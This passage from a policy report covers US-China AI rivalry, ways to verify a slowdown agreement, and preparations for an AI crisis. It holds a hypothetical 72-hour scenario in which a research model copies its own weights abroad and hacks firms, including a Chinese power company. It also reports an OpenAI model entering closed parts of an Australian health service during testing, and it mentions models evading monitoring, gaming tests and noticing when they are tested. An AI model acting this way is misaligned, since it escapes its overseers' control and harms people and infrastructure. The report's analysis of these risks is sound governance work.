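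Moonshot is especially exposed to the chip rule because it got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Six extra months is longer than the 126 days of lead that the United States is expected to lose from a 60-day wait, so against Moonshot, at least, the chip rule could more than make up for the wait.

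That comparison assumes the rule works. Chinese companies may find other ways to rent chips, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to stress the harm. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the controls also give Beijing more incentive to speed up its own chip industry. Alexander answers that China would pursue its own chips anyway. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The controls therefore probably widen the US lead for the next few years, but they also add to Beijing's suspicion that the US is trying to contain China.

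A developer or country with a wider lead must still decide when to use it. If it uses a month of that lead for caution in 2026, it may not have that month in 2028, when models could be far more dangerous and the same month could improve safety more. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk but points out that American companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing their models. If they race ahead before fixing that, China could have the most powerful American system soon after its developer does. Slowing down now to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead later, when the risks are greater.

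## Whether rivals could check that each had slowed

Rivals that slowed down together could avoid falling behind, but each would need to know that the other was keeping its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that rivals are unlikely to manage without verification, because the side that kept the agreement could be at a disadvantage and still suffer an accident caused by the side that cheated.

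*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an agreement may be unnecessary if the United States can hold its lead through strict export controls and very strong security. But those measures would give China no reason to slow down.

Verification does not have to be perfect. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a standard result to work out how good it must be. Suppose successful cheating is worth *G* to a government, getting caught costs it *F*, and the chance of getting caught is *p*. Cheating pays on average when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pF*, or

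*p* < *G*/(*G* + *F*).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance has to be 95 percent. Officials who expect the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would therefore be very hard to deter, unless the penalty was also enormous.

### What there is to observe

An agreement has to name something each side can check. Large training runs are the easiest to check because they occupy thousands of chips for months and use a lot of electricity.

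The use of AI to build AI is much harder to observe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for tracking it: the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. All three come from internal records, so a foreign government would have to trust the company or send someone to inspect them.

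People worry about what models can do, but inspectors can test only the models they know about. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed data on three unreleased models. A rival that watched only public releases would have missed the strongest, which, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), scored 186.3 on the company's index of general capability, against 179.4 for its best public model.

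*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* describes how developers could agree on a minimum time between releases and lengthen it by, say, two weeks after each new model. The idea is appealing, but rivals could check only when a company releases a model, not how it uses the model before then.

### Finding chips and data centers

Counting chips is easiest at the factory, because few companies make advanced AI chips and the memory those chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from there to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work with today's supply chain, although some details remain unsolved. Tracking Huawei's chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

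The method misses chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the total.

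Governments can already use satellites to find the largest data centers without anyone's permission. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four below that size. A building with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A building with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

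These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even an underwater data center is technically possible, though satellites would probably detect its construction or maintenance, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use power so steadily. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six did. British Columbia's electricity company used a similar method against cannabis growers who were stealing power. It reduced the theft by more than 80 percent by comparing the electricity it sent out with the amounts on customers' meters.

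Meter data would miss a site that generates its own power, and a cluster inside a large factory would be hard to pick out. A bigger weakness is that the country under inspection supplies the readings. Parshall's results apply where inspectors can trust the meters, so they show that the US government could catch an American company cheating, but not that it could catch the Chinese government.

### How large a hidden data center would have to be

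The number of chips a secret project needs depends on the size of the training run and the time available. Parshall assumes that an H100 performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, using low-precision arithmetic. Running continuously for 740 days, about two years, one chip would complete 5 × 10²² operations, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 20,000 chips in that time. At 1.6 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would need 32 megawatts.

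Under a strict treaty that also slowed research, the longest training run worth starting would last roughly two years. At today's pace, the limit is about four and a half months by Parshall's formula, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake any longer one. The table applies the same assumptions to both deadlines.

| Size of training run | Two years | Four and a half months |
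|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 200 chips, 0.3 MW | 1,100 chips, 1.7 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2,000 chips, 3 MW | 11,000 chips, 17 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | 20,000 chips, 32 MW | 107,000 chips, 170 MW |

Satellites would probably notice a site that completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in four and a half months, unless it was well hidden, but they could easily miss one that took two years. Secret training is therefore harder to catch under a long moratorium, when a cheater can take its time, than under a modest slowdown, when a slow project would soon be out of date.

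A cheater could also divide the work among many small sites that each train a copy of the model and regularly exchange updates. By Parshall's estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each, and some 235,000 businesses and other locations in the United States use enough power to hide such a site. If inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of these locations, the chance of missing all 130 sites is (1 − *f*)¹³⁰. To get that below 5 percent, they need to visit about 2.3 percent of the locations, or fewer than 3,000 a year for two years. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

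A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 small sites, and inspections would rise to about 24,000 a year. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors sometimes missed the chips, they would need to make more visits.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Most chips would be in known data centers, where inspectors would have to tell forbidden training runs from permitted work. Chips could keep records of their own activity for inspectors to analyze. This would give inspectors the clearest view, and many chips already have some of the necessary security features. But China might not trust records from American-designed chips, and owners might have to replace older chips.

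Inspectors could instead attach devices to existing equipment. Some would intercept data passing between chips, and others would measure power use. Both governments could examine the devices first. Baker and colleagues think that these devices and the chips' own records could eventually work, but that a determined government could probably get around them until researchers make much more progress.

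Inspectors could also check a developer's training logs. The developer would declare what it had run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts on a small cluster that both sides trusted. If the results differed, the declaration was false. They could also compare the total declared work with the electricity the data center had used. This would expose a large run left out of the logs, unless it used chips that the developer had never declared. Researchers still need ways to recognize data or code designed to fool the test. Inspectors would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so both sides would want strong protection against theft.

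### People on the inside

Embedded evaluators can examine things that no sensor measures, such as how much AI contributes to research. The best trial so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

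That is a reasonable concern, and it would be far stronger if the evaluator came from China. METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what it meant. Evaluators are available now, but even cooperative ones with excellent access may be unable to tell a rival government how fast a company is progressing.

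Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. A secret project needs electricians and technicians as well as researchers, and any of them might talk. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one repair visit a year, so a project with 130 sites would keep at least one or two people busy with repairs alone. Governments could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, or use their own spies. All these methods depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They would probably work better against a private company than against a government that imprisons people for revealing state secrets.

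### When better algorithms replace chips

Every method that relies on finding chips becomes weaker if developers can build a dangerous model with fewer of them. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

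California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models their safety rules cover. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold could miss capable models and that regulators should lower it to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four international proposals with numerical caps. Two would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, though both would require a license from 10²⁵. MIRI's draft treaty, which sets the cap at 10²⁴, would probably have stopped these Claude models.

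How quickly regulators would have to lower a cap depends on the pace of research. Parshall uses estimates that algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, but would become only 1.5 times as efficient each year under a treaty like MIRI's. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ after about two years at the first rate, or after five to six years at the second. Following that tenfold drop, a secret project that had two years to train the model would need 200 chips instead of 2,000.

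Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in November. Developers would set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss sums up general ability in one number and is available before the later stages of training, which may be riskier. Unlike a limit on computing power, it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

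Kaplan values loss as a research tool but argues against relying on it as a limit, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning, as the figures reported by 机器之心 show. Loss is also comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
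| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit on loss set between the values for OpenAI's two models would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, since customers never see the loss. A model's capabilities are harder to disguise, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

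Kaplan's last reason is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat if the rewards contain mistakes. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's tests. But the best-behaved model also seemed the most aware of being tested, so this evidence is weak. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. This combination is much better than any single number, but most of these measurements require access that no government has yet offered a rival.

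backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One reader replied that secret projects would be easier than *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Another, Vladimir Nesov, thought the effect on such agreements depended on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need, and pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest may have used more.

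Researchers also need chips to test ideas for better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. In this model, if AI gave a company ten times as much research labor but no extra chips, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If the company lost nine-tenths of its research chips, progress would slow by almost two-thirds. A limit on research computing power could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, if inspectors could tell experiments from ordinary use.

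Small secret projects may also benefit less from new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many techniques help most in large training runs. In an invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Smaller gains for secret projects would give inspectors some extra time, but nobody has measured how much.

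### A ban that held and a ban that failed

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from arms control, beginning with a dispute in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal. Both countries stopped testing in the open air, and the treaty worked because each could detect forbidden tests from outside the other's borders, without inspectors.

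However, they carried out hundreds more tests underground and kept improving their weapons. A limit on large training runs could have a similar result if developers kept to it and put their effort into algorithms and reinforcement learning.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Satellite photographs proved little because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the truth, and Russia's president admitted it in 1992. The Soviet Union could cheat for so long because the treaty gave no one the right to inspect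 its laboratories. Even inspectors might have struggled to tell permitted work from forbidden work, and inspecting AI research poses the same difficulty.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting how many gigawatts of data centers the United States and China can add. Its checks are modeled on those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would declare their sites, and inspectors would account for chips instead of nuclear material and could visit at short notice. The plan shares the main strength of the 1963 treaty, because a gigawatt data center is visible from space. But the nuclear system has a mixed record. Before 1991, Iraq hid a weapons program while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. A hidden data center could also train a strong model with far less than a gigawatt.

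### Wagman's pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement that would not set a pace for AI development. Shlomit Wagman led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the international body that sets rules in that field. Wagman doubts that Washington and Beijing will soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, escape oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe.

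The two governments would therefore agree in advance on warning signs and on the response each sign would trigger. Signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each government is better off keeping the agreement.

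The pact has a big advantage in an emergency, because officials would not have to negotiate the response while the danger grew. It would also require less at the start than a moratorium, since nobody would have to slow down until the signs appeared.

Some doubt that China would sign a deal to slow AI development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will reject any such deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get one in which both countries slow down. Such a threat could also raise the penalty for cheating in Parshall's formula, but it would confirm Beijing's suspicion that the real aim is containment. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold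 War's nuclear treaties.

The warning signs are a harder problem. Most would appear first inside a company, and people there may not recognize them, as happened at OpenAI in May. Wagman sees embedded evaluators as part of the answer, but points out that they check a company on behalf of its own government and do not reassure a rival. A government that wanted to continue could also argue that an ambiguous sign did not count, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests many will be ambiguous.

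*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. The dialogue that the governments agreed on in September gives them a place to discuss warning signs. A sudden increase in chips or electricity would be the easiest sign to start with, because each side could check it partly from outside. A sign such as AI taking over a company's research would give a more direct warning, but only if the two governments accepted evaluators they both trusted.

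## Whether a crisis would bring agreement, and what must be ready before it

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks, but neither has accepted inspectors from the other side or limits on its own developers. Some researchers think it will take a crisis to change this. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue this in detail in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March paper for Chatham House, a British think tank. They do not want a crisis, but want governments to be ready to use one.

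### The deadlock, and how a crisis might break it

Wilkinson and colleagues think better summits will not produce binding rules, because the main players want different things. The United States can regulate its own companies at any time, so it gains little from a treaty that restricts them. China cannot accept checks that let outsiders examine its models' weights and training. Many other countries are reluctant to demand strict rules because they fear losing access to American or Chinese technology. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to carry out its AI Act.

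A crisis could change these calculations by making inaction worse than cooperation. Companies and officials who oppose new rules would find it harder to block them, and leaders would have to decide quickly. But the opportunity would not last, because the public would lose interest and opponents would regroup.

The deadlock has eased a little since March. Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that governments can start talking without a crisis.

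The historical cases that Wilkinson and colleagues cite had very different results:

| Crisis | What followed | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and helping them respond | The International Atomic Energy Agency and its voluntary guidelines |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Closer monitoring of international payments and more security cooperation | An international body against money laundering |
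| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Stronger national cyber agencies, but few international rules | National agencies, with no international body in charge |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Mostly separate national responses, and a weak global agreement in 2025 | The World Health Organization, which could not enforce its advice |

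COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, far more than the other four crises combined, yet it produced one of the weakest agreements. The size of a disaster therefore seems to matter less than what governments have prepared beforehand. After Chernobyl, diplomats adopted the two conventions in only five months, partly because they could build on guidelines the nuclear agency had published before the accident.

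Five famous cases are a small sample, and they leave out the many crises that changed nothing. None of them made governments stop the dangerous activity. Most countries with nuclear reactors kept running them after Chernobyl, and banks kept lending after 2008. The cases are fairly good evidence that an AI crisis could bring incident warnings and outside testing, but much weaker evidence that it could bring a moratorium.

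The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer comparison, because it involved two hostile powers in an arms race. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed the ban on nuclear tests above ground. Here, too, much of the work had been done before the crisis. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft of the test ban two months earlier, and negotiators in Moscow later finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

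### How a crisis could speed up the race

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 led to competition rather than agreement. Two weeks later, Stalin turned a small Soviet research project into a crash program to build the bomb. Talks at the United Nations on international control of atomic energy failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. An AI disaster could also make other countries want the technology that caused it. If a model accidentally shut down a country's power grid, generals elsewhere might conclude that they needed a model that could do so deliberately.

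Governments may also hide an accident. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing about Chernobyl for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Foreign governments have no comparable way to detect that a developer has lost control of a model.

They may instead mistake an accident for an attack. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health-statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if officials in Beijing found an American company's model inside a Chinese health service, they might well suspect spies. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed.

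In their 2024 loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues expect the US government to take over the most dangerous AI development and seek a deal with China. If China agreed to limits that both sides could verify, a treaty might follow. If it did not, the United States might run its own secret project while denying China chips and research, and the resulting race could leave scientists too little time to make the systems safe.

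A recent spying scandal did less damage to US-China relations than it could have. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy shortly before Trump and Xi met in November. The presidents met anyway, and AsiaOne quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the spying allegations did not come up. But a blackout in Shanghai or Chicago would be a more severe test than a scandal about one executive.

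### What would make agreement more likely

Agreement is more likely if both sides can quickly see what happened. Banking regulators understood fairly well how one bank's failure could bring down others, whereas governments still argue about where COVID-19 came from. In an AI crisis, the best evidence would probably be the developer's logs of what its model did, if the developer had kept them and was willing to share them.

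Whether a crisis brings agreement also depends on who it hurts. All the major economies lost money in the 2008 financial crisis, which gave them a common reason to act. If an AI accident damaged only American infrastructure, some officials in Washington would see it as a gain for China and want to catch up or retaliate.

Agreement would be easiest after an accident that hurt several countries and left clear records, and hardest after a destructive cyberattack on one rival country that nobody could trace. Governments cannot choose who is hurt, but they can arrange in advance how they would talk to each other and what they would propose.

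Even the best conditions for agreement help only if people are still in control after the crisis. Supporters of a moratorium think people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligence. If they are right, waiting for a crisis would be a terrible way to get a treaty, although the preparations would still be useful in a smaller emergency.

### What the United States has done since 2024

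Wasil and colleagues divided an effective response into three steps: someone detects the threat, the warning reaches senior officials, and those officials act in time. In 2024 they found gaps in all three. Developers had to give the government the results of certain safety tests, but they did not have to report a dangerous ability in a model if staff noticed it during ordinary work. An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI. They recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with experts on duty, an AI emergency office, written plans and regular drills.

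In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind those reporting duties. His own order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." It asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. It also tells agencies to develop tests of models' hacking skills and to set up a clearinghouse for information on software flaws (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

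This review could help officials detect a dangerous model before the public gets it. But it is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The review also comes late if the danger begins while a company is still using a model internally.

Critics think the arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could also share them with foreign governments. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid the usual rulemaking and accountability. These objections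 can hold even though the order has no formal power, because after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company might comply with a request for fear of what officials would do if it refused.

The White House added a second order and an agreement with the industry on September 29. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government has probably become better at detecting threats since 2024. There is less public evidence of progress on the other two steps, though some emergency plans may be secret.

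### Seven preparations

Wasil et al. and Wilkinson et al. recommend many of the same measures. The table shows which of the three choices each measure would make easier, and what was publicly in place in early December 2026.

| Preparation | Choice it eases most | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs agreed in advance | Stopping or continuing | Some developers, in their own policies; no shared US–China list |
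| Legal power to halt a model | Company or public interest | The EU in part; a bill in the US Congress |
| One agency in charge | Company or public interest | No US agency named by Congress |
| Incident reporting | Company or public interest | The EU and California; New York from January |
| Technical bodies with standing | Stopping or continuing | Government institutes that test models, mostly by agreement with developers |
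| A leaders' hotline | National advantage or shared safety | Agreed by the United States and China, with no announced start date |
| A treaty drafted beforehand | National advantage or shared safety | Private drafts, such as MIRI's |

Wagman's proposed pact is based on warning signs, which let leaders settle the hardest question, when to stop, while they are calm. An executive who stops because a rule requires it also looks less weak than one who stops alone. A sign works best when people with the same evidence would agree on whether it has appeared. They would agree on whether "the model has copied its weights outside the company," for example, but would probably argue over whether "the model shows dangerous autonomy."

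Any power to halt models has to allow for false alarms. Suppose officials could order a company to shut down a model for three days, and only one alarm in 20 was real. If Anthropic lost all its sales for three days, it would lose about $550 million at its third-quarter rate, or $11 billion over the 20 shutdowns for each real emergency. That would be worthwhile if a shutdown could prevent the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from an AI botnet, but not if it only prevented an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

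Officials could make false alarms much less disruptive by first halting only training and internal research, while customers kept using older models. The order could expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, which would partly answer Heath's objection. The EU's power is slower and narrower. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market and fine it for refusing, but this would not stop the company from using the model in California.

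Without one agency in charge, people closer to the danger have to guess how to respond. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, and some British hospital organizations shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the June order gives separate cybersecurity tasks to several bodies, each with its own deadline. That is a normal way to divide routine work, but it does not tell an engineer whom to call in an emergency. Incident reports are also of little use if the office that receives them has no power to act.

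Technical bodies could tell leaders whether an alarm is real. Wilkinson and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crises and enough money for it. Britain originally promised its institute £100 million over two years, which they say is less than the major developers spend in a week. A British or American institute would also struggle to convince the Chinese government that an American model had acted without orders. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests that the United States and China could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. Experts who had exchanged information for a year would be more likely to believe each other in a crisis.

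The hotline is further along, though Bessent gave no start date when he described it on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wants the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

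In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, made a more specific proposal. Her hotline with China would cover major malfunctions, loss of control over an autonomous system, and other serious incidents that threaten either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

Governments can take longer to agree on what to report than to set up a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline for eight years before they formally agreed in 1971 to notify each other of dangerous nuclear accidents. A government can also refuse to answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.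 Officials who already speak every month have less reason to treat a call as a trick or a concession.

A treaty drafted beforehand saves time, but a long one may still be too much to settle in a week. MIRI's draft covers chips, training runs and research, and governments would want to argue about all three. A one-page standstill would be easier to agree on. For 30 days, each side could stop its largest training runs, preserve its logs and promise not to retaliate while experts investigated. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly recommend modular agreements, so that leaders can use the parts that suit the crisis.

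Some of these preparations depend on others. A president who offers Xi a 30-day standstill needs the legal power to make American companies obey it. Trump could ask them to stop and might try to use older emergency laws, but Beijing would have good reason to doubt a promise that one company could break.

### The first 72 hours of one emergency

Suppose that on a Friday night, an American developer's research model copies its own weights to a rented data center in Southeast Asia. The copy then hacks into several companies, including an electricity company in China, to get more computing power. Nobody at the developer ordered this. The table compares how the emergency would unfold with and without the seven preparations.

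| Time | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 hours | Engineers notice strange network traffic and disagree about whether it matters. The model keeps working. | The engineers recognize an agreed warning sign. They stop the model, lock down its weights and call the agency in charge. |
| 6 to 24 hours | Chinese investigators trace the break-in to an American company and suspect the US government. | Washington uses the hotline to tell Beijing what has happened and which addresses to block. It asks the data center's host country to disconnect the machines. |
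| 24 to 48 hours | The developer realizes that its model has escaped. Its lawyers discuss what to disclose, and the White House calls several agencies. | Technical experts in both countries compare logs and find no sign that a person directed the copy. |
| 48 to 72 hours | China retaliates with a cyberattack. American officials who see only that attack urge developers to build better cyberweapons. | The two governments begin a 30-day standstill while they search for other copies. |

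Wasil and colleagues recommend three steps in the first 48 hours: halt the dangerous system's development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. The developer could take the first two steps without a new law. In the version where the developer is unprepared, it loses most of a day because nobody has decided what the strange traffic means or who is allowed to stop the model.

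The call to Beijing matters most if it comes before Chinese investigators reach their own conclusion. An American warning at hour 12 is an admission that could embarrass the developer, but by hour 40 the same explanation sounds like an excuse. The call also gives the electricity company time to protect itself, so Chinese officials benefit even if they do not fully believe the explanation.

The prepared version could still fail. The copy might move to another data center before anyone disconnects it. The Chinese government might accept the warning but reject the standstill, especially if its own developers were close to catching up. American officials might hesitate to share logs that reveal how the model works.

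It also assumes that the engineers recognize the warning sign within six hours. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of trouble in May 2026, but the company did not understand them until July. If the developer in this example needed a week, Chinese investigators would reach their conclusion first, and the hotline and the draft treaty would have to dispel suspicion rather than prevent it.
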